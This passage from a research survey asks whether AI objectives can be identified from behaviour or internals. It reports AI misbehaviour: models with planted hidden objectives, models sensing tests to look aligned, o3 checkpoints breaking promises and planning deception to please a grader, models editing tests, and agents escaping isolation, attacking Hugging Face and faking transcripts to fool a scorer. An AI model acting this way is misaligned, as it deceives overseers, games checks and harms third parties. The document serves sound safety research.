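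| Type | Usual level | Usual result, both models (A / B) | Fixed at level 1, model 1 (A / B) | Fixed at level 1, model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, where an AI using either one would choose B. They also make the same predictions about types 1 and 4, who are at level 1 anyway. Their predictions differ for the other three types, whom nobody has seen at level 1. With the new drug, an AI with model 1 would expect treatment B to work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so it would choose B. An AI with model 2 would expect 40% for B and 80% for A, so it would choose A.

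### When an observer can rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to exclude a choice. If the AI picks one treatment for everybody, their condition for ruling out A comes to this:

*P*_B(level 1 and recovery) − *P*_A(level 1 and recovery) > 1 − *P*_A(level 1)

The left side is B's advantage among patients already at level 1, as a share of all patients. The right side is the share of patients whom nobody has seen at level 1. For those patients, the observer assumes the worst about B and the best about A. If B still does better overall, no model that fits the data could make the AI choose A. Otherwise, at least one could.

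In the example, the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so A stays possible. The difference, −0.4, is the lowest advantage the AI could expect from B, and it occurs under model 2. The same calculation for ruling out B gives −0.8.

Suppose instead, with invented figures, that 90% of patients were at level 1 during training under either treatment. If 60% of all patients were at level 1 and recovered with B, and 30% with A, then B's lead of 30 percentage points would exceed the 10% of patients not seen at level 1, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. Behaviour in training is therefore a good guide to a new environment if the new conditions were common in training. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the range.

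If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much data they have. Some information about the change can help, but it isn't always enough. Bellot and colleagues supposed, without saying why, that 90% of the new patients were at level 1, up from 40%, and their method still couldn't rule out either treatment.

The range also widens if the AI has learned a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of cases where a patient recovers. The lowest advantage it could expect from B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the substitute relates to recovery, the lowest advantage falls to −1, and we can infer nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour.

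These are worst-case results. They count every model that fits the observations, however contrived, and training may make some of those models far more likely than others. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, an observer who predicts that the medical AI will keep choosing B may well be right.

### Correct labels that fit two goals

The theorem about ambiguous training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies the same reasoning to human labels. If the AI in the paper's code example learns from an engineer's labels, and all of them are right, then "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" get the same score on every training example. The two objectives differ only on code with faults that the engineer would miss.

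The paper calls an AI with the second goal an evaluation simulator. It proves that training may produce one even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and that training doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it might not apply to a training method that used evidence from inside the network.

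Adding harder examples can make the problem worse. If the engineer mislabels some of them in a way the AI can learn, the labels separate the two goals, but training on them rewards the wrong one. The paper proves that every agent that is fully capable at the training task will then predict the engineer's opinion instead of the truth. More labels of the same kind won't help, but an observer could try to separate the goals by changing what the AI believes about its evaluator.

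### Objectives read from the course of training

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers, and may not know exactly what earns a high score. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that takes copies of a language model saved at different points in training and looks for objectives that explain how its answers changed. It needs several copies because a finished model's answers show only where training ended.

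Obj-Disco builds up its explanation one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts on which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.
2. Another language model reads the answers that successive copies gave to those prompts and describes, in words, what is changing.
3. The method picks the description that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. It keeps that objective only if several language models, working from the description, score answers in much the same way, and if the scores follow a regular trend over training.

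To test the result, the researchers trained a new model on the objectives they had found and scored it with the original reward. It consistently earned more than 90% of what a model trained on the original reward earned.

The researchers also tested Obj-Disco on a publicly available reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, it found that the reward model favoured specific advice and longer answers, but also "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, with another language model judging which objectives were misaligned. Asking a model to suggest objectives from a random sample of answers never found one. Checking a hand-written list of 15 objectives came closer to Obj-Disco's result, finding one in 44.1% of trials.

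The intermediate copies seem to help. In a small comparison, a version given only the first and last copies found the problem in one trial out of four, while the full method found it in three out of four. But the full method missed the problem in about two fifths of the 34 trials, so finding no problem in a single run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Obj-Disco uses more than behaviour, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It has the reward's score for every answer and looks for a description in words that matches those scores. It can therefore be used to find out what a specified objective rewards when nobody can read that from the reward model itself. It is less informative about what the trained model would pursue in a new situation. In CoinRun, for example, the agent would have improved at both "get the coin" and "get to the end" from one saved copy to the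 next, and each description would have explained the reward equally well.

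## Can an objective be found by looking inside the system?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify an objective, but their theorem doesn't apply to someone who can also examine the mechanism. Researchers who have a network's weights can search its activations for a representation of a goal, then change that representation and see whether the network pursues a different goal.

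### The channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of a network with 3.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The network was one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, from the version of their experiment that kept the cheese within a five-by-five area at the corner. The study examined what the agent did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

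Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4%. These distances wouldn't have helped if the network had chosen between the two goals at random. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation influences which one it pursues, much as Dorn and colleagues had suspected of their own agents. The formula is only a partial account, since it was wrong in 17.6% of the mazes.

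Somewhat oddly, the straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. The network was therefore more likely to head for cheese just behind a wall than the length of the route alone would suggest.

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test these 11, they ran the network in 200 mazes and replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also affect the network in some other way.

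When the researchers set just one of the network's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the typical probability of each step along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. That is limited control, since at 0.7 per step the network has only a 3% chance of walking ten steps without a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

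Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a representation of a goal, but one could also call them the network's information about where the cheese is. A network that avoided cheese would need the same information.

Another of their experiments fits this second description. They recorded how the activations changed when a maze contained cheese, and subtracted that difference while the network ran. The network then behaved much as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the difference didn't make it go to the cheese more often, though it might have if the difference represented the strength of a desire. When they swapped in channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network ignored the imaginary cheese, as it often ignores real cheese there. Something else in the network determines whether it goes to the cheese, and Mini and colleagues didn't locate it.

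### Objectives hidden on purpose

Nobody knew the maze network's goals in advance, so there was no answer to check the findings against. Researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting an objective in a language model and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that the second round of training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

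Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations down into features a person can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

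Access clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show which kind mattered. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and finding the documents about biases in that data would have given any team a very large hint. The researchers also got information about the objective without examining any activations, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Its output then included things that it left out when writing as the assistant.

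Automated audits have had lower success rates. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the planted objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model in varied ways, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. It also did better on models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents, as in the original game, than on models that had learned it from demonstrations. The original game may therefore have been easy. The auditors in that game also had good reason to think the model was hiding something, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether it is.

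### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model with no planted objective. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

The model took a best available step 97.3% of the time in grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time in grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. We would expect these results from a system whose goal is to reach the square.

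Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps took it towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, with the key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The second figure is limited evidence that keys influenced the model's route. Collecting the key on that route required no detour, and a model unaffected by keys might take it about half the time. The 17% is stronger evidence, because that layout had no door to open and steps towards the key could take the model off its best path.

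Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress that association. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do so by playing the same game.

The model might also take wrong steps because it misrepresents the grid. To check, the researchers trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations. Before the model began to reason, the better type of probe was right about 70 to 75% of the time. It usually placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded by the probe.

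This suggests that many of the model's errors came from a blurred map rather than from pursuing something else. But its steps matched the real grid better than the decoded map, the reverse of what one would expect if the model acted on that map. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of steps were best on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map.

Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blur, since the probe often marks several neighbouring squares as the goal and they had to pick one. When they accepted steps that suited any of several likely positions, the map did better than the real grid. That comparison favours the map, however, because a looser standard counts more steps as right whatever the model is doing.

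Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the next step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five steps right only 7.3% of the time, though the rate for guessing is 0.1%. It predicted sequences of five or more steps better before the reasoning than after it, which may mean the model had narrowed its focus to the next step.

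Finally, the researchers patched in activations from grids where the player or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer, at the positions in the text where the probes had decoded the map, didn't change the model's steps. The steps changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or immediately before the answer. These preliminary experiments leave open whether the decoded map influences where the model goes.

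### Why a represented goal may not drive action

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, as the Sokoban probe for the player's own steps suggested. It can also use the information for some other purpose. A language model has to represent other people's goals to follow a story or help a user, so a feature that stands for "deceive the buyer" might be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is reading about a fraud. In the auditing game, a model that had read the documents about biased reward models but had never learned to exploit the biases would presumably represent them too.

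A representation that normally guides a system's actions may not determine what it does in a particular case. This happened when Leela's look-ahead found the winning move but its last layer overrode it.

Researchers get better evidence by changing the represented goal and checking whether the system's behaviour changes to match. They should include situations they didn't use to find the representation, and check that similar changes elsewhere in the network have less effect. The maze experiments partly meet this standard for the cheese's location, but the grid-world patching doesn't.

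Researchers want to know in advance which features will pass such a test. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour.

### What can a safety assurance rest on?

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to use before anyone can fully answer these questions. The argument for looking inside the model starts with the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so developers have to rely on tests in more limited settings.

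Models can also recognise those tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases.

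Access to the internals revealed something the tests had missed. But the researchers weakened the model's awareness of the test and then observed its behaviour, so they were still inferring a motive from behaviour rather than reading it from the activations. The 8% is also a rough figure, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem and steering can have side effects.

Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how an evaluation works and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests still had some value.

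Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check its motives, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and may change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts, which makes good behaviour in familiar settings weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

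Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that inspect a model's activations while it runs, and investigations into the causes of misbehaviour such as recent attacks on real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

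Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues describe it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. Nanda had also argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers who find no deception inside a model can't rule it out, because their methods leave part of the network's activity unexplained. Nanda recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

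The field's record supports some caution. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an Astral Codex Ten post, describes how seemingly clear features turned out to be vague. One that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and using the maps for practical work such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

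### Safe because of its goals, or because of its limits?

A developer could be confident that a model is safe without knowing its objective, if the model isn't capable of doing much harm. METR largely judged Anthropic's models this way in October 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. It based this on the company's experience with earlier models, its training of the current ones, and its assessment of their alignment. The report also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

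Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR hadn't examined the models itself.

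An assurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after getting much wider access to the company's data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

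Developers would need better evidence about the objectives of more capable models, and an audit that finds nothing may not provide much. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 6%.

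## Do language models trained on reward pursue the task or the grade?

Reinforcement learning changes a language model according to the scores that a grader, usually an automated process, gives its outputs. The model might learn to pursue what its developers want, or it might learn to pursue high scores, which would be a hidden objective that nobody planted.

Suppose a grader gives full marks to any program that passes its tests, and only working programs pass. A model that pursues a solution to the user's problem and one that pursues full marks will both write working programs and earn the same reward. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two goals that had earned the same reward by moving the coin. Developers can't separate the task from the grade so easily, because a model that pursues high grades will still do whatever the grader rewards when the situation changes.

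*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The AI researcher Alex Turner has pointed out that a system can earn high scores without representing reward. Such a system, like the racing boat in its lagoon, is not reward-seeking under this definition.

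### Why not just ask?

Some models write openly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved during training. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the user.

In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%. They must sometimes have acted to please it without writing about it, so reading their reasoning would miss some cases.

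Another approach is to state in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another, then see which the model follows. But the model may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. A model pursuing a good grade might make the same choice as one loyal to the user if it guessed that the test rewarded loyalty.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

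Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test, by fine-tuning it on made-up documents:

1. They pick a choice that makes no difference to whether a program works. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. It writes as many again in which users prefer loops. The documents describe only these preferences and never how AI models respond to them, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
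3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with nothing in the prompt about who prefers what.

If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

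A positive gap means the model favours the grader, and a negative gap means it favours users. Averages over several tasks and styles use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described only one party's preferences. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it used them. A model that cared only about users might likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

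### Models with known aims

The researchers checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

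It did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified model had also favoured the grader there, and training moved it towards users on every set of tasks, but not always far enough for it to favour them.

This makes a change in the gap more trustworthy than the gap's size. If the documents about graders are more convincing than those about users, every gap will be too large, but a comparison of two stages of the same model should be much less affected. The check is also limited because the researchers planted these aims with a fairly small number of examples, and an aim that develops over a long period of reinforcement learning might behave differently.

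### Breaking a promise

The researchers then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, none of them the version the public used, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

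Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a certain file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant it the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which each checkpoint made the promise and broke it:

| Beliefs the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
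|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises in the second row than in the first. The late checkpoint instead broke more in the first row, by 78 points, while the early checkpoint did so by only 16. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

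The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before any fine-tuning, so the result does not show that the documents taught it to lie. The big change was in the other copy, which largely stopped breaking its promise. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already acted as though graders rewarded finished tasks. Both sets of documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it had started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

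In one late run, the model recalled what both parties wanted, reasoned that its work would fail the tests if it kept its word, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. This is a very clear case of choosing the grade over the task, though the researchers picked it by hand.

Such runs may not be typical. In the coding-style tests, when the checkpoints mentioned anyone's preferences in their reasoning, they were nearly always the grader's. A model that doesn't think of its developers' wishes can't be knowingly overriding them. Each of Højmark and colleagues' three trained models best recalled what its own favoured party wanted, so they regard better recall as a sign of what a model cares about. But the coding results are stronger evidence that the grader's wishes guide the model than that the model weighs them against anyone else's.

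### How firm is the trend?

The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training depended on the task. It was clear for short Python problems and for the coding style used in the promise task, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and tasks that included an ethical dilemma. On the dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often, which could widen the gap without any change in the model's goals. When the researchers kept only the runs where the model correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew. This suggests that better recall does not fully explain the growth, but the data are limited because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on ten of the 14 sets of tasks.

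The prompt-based test found no such rise in the same checkpoints, and on many comparisons the gap fell. Højmark and colleagues blame the prompt-based test for the disagreement, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training. They also point out that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being evaluated and generally followed instructions in prompts less well. Even so, the case for the fine-tuning method would be stronger if it didn't rely on that expectation about training.

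A model might also recognise the implanted beliefs as a test. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspected this and found one transcript, in which the model wrote that the information about graders might be a red herring. The search would have missed any suspicion that a model did not write down.

The method also cannot show why a model seeks a high grade. One model might seek approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid being retrained, so that it can pursue some other aim later. Both would change their coding style to suit the grader and get the same score. They might behave differently once no grader could affect them, because the second model would then have no reason to seek approval.

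### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding problems with a reward for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. A model could learn this as a narrow habit, without any wider tendency to pursue what graders reward. In that case, documents about list comprehensions shouldn't affect it any more than they affect an ordinary model.

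The documents had a much larger effect on the model that had learned to cheat than on the original model. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original and 86 in the model that had learned to cheat. These figures are for comprehensions on short Python problems. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something general about satisfying graders.

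The other model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's independent observation that Kimi took to reward-seeking less strongly. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, using largely the same documents, the rate of comprehensions varied by 4 to 6 points. That variation is far smaller than the rise for gpt-oss-120b, but it makes the rise for Kimi less certain.

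### From cheating to other misconduct

A general interest in pleasing graders might also change how a model behaves outside coding. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models that learn reward hacking in training also behave worse on prompts unlike their training prompts.

Changing the instructions can reduce this spread. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model during training to do what would otherwise count as cheating. The model can still earn the reward by using the exploit, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions.

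*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both results in a simple training environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Learning to cheat increased other misbehaviour, and inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions but not the reward, reduced it. So the reward alone doesn't determine what else a model learns from earning it.

The remedy is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

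*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to get the same protection from made-up documents. This failed, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had accepted their content. The documents did influence later training when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one.

This matters for Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on such documents to change a model's beliefs. A shallow belief would poorly explain a gap of 78 points, since the documents clearly changed what the model did. But it could easily explain a gap near zero, so a model that shows no reward-seeking in this test may simply not have absorbed the documents.

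Teaching a model good rules first doesn't always prevent cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on similar tasks, and continuing to reward it for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. On short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks, it still cheated less than a model given the same coding training without the constitution.

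Having rules also made the models more likely to make excuses for breaking them. In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The models with a constitution still gave harmful answers, but before 92% of them they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

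### What did the agents want in July 2026?

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

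METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved by the required method. They had found the correct answers another way, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used that method, so they put great effort into finding ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

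This false belief is some of the best evidence about the agents' motives. As in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the agents acted on what they thought the grader rewarded, which here differed from what it actually rewarded. If they had only wanted to carry out the task as instructed, they would have had no reason to fake their transcripts. But nobody ran the same agents without the false belief for comparison.

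METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and label their apparent reasons. An agent could have several. The most common ones, and the wish to help others, came out as follows:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
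| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be mainly after the scorer, and about 30% after solutions or records. METR didn't check the labels in detail and thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want old records to learn how scoring worked. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

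The agents probably did not misunderstand the rules. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it amounted to social engineering.

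The desire for a high grade doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. Many of them thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have felt they had little to lose, but they also wrote about helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for some of this behaviour. METR didn't investigate that possibility.

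All of this relies heavily on what the agents wrote. They seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning and showed little interest in disguising it, so it is probably more candid than the action transcripts they tried to fake. The analysis is less reliable, because METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models METR identified in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had given a misleading account.

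About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the other model, a research system that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigation didn't cover how the model's behaviour had developed during training, so the incident can't show whether rewarding it for high grades had taught it to pursue them.

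## Is there always an objective to be known?

Asking whether a model pursues the task or the grade assumes that it pursues something. A trained network might have no single objective separable from the way it computes its answers. Alex Turner has argued that people often believe there is one because they misunderstand what reward does.

### What reward does in training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The essay covers algorithms such as REINFORCE, which in its simplest form changes a network's weights θ after each action by

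α · *R* · ∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*)

Here *a* is the action the network took in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last part gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Reward only multiplies the change, and the network needn't receive it as an input. If the robot acted because it saw rubbish, a positive reward strengthens its response to rubbish.

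Even if the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. To come to want reward, the robot would first have to act on such thoughts and then be rewarded for doing so.

Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching something red when every door is red. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume thorough exploration, which is impractical for a real robot because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

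### Could a model come to want reward anyway?

Turner argued only that reward probably wouldn't be an agent's main goal. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden added that when people score an AI's work, the AI can almost always gain a little by working out what they will rate most highly.

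Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent might come to value the task early on, while doing the task and getting reward still coincide. If it then understood its situation, it might avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward instead. What the agent ends up valuing therefore depends largely on what it learns first and how often doing the task and getting reward fail to coincide.

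Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that this makes thoughts about reward possible from the start, and that training may well strengthen them. The later o3 checkpoints fit this account, since they adapted more to what they believed the grader would reward. Reward still only scaled the changes to their weights, but those changes may have strengthened thoughts about graders, among other things.

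Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisers, objected that it already contained Turner's main point. But the paper's mesa-objective is still an objective represented inside the network, whereas Turner expects a loose collection of heuristics that different contexts activate for much of training. Christiano also thought that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably aren't purely optimising anything.

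### Sums from small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a collection of this kind in language models doing simple sums. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of the work for each type of sum. (A neuron here is a single number that the network computes within a layer.)

When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these.

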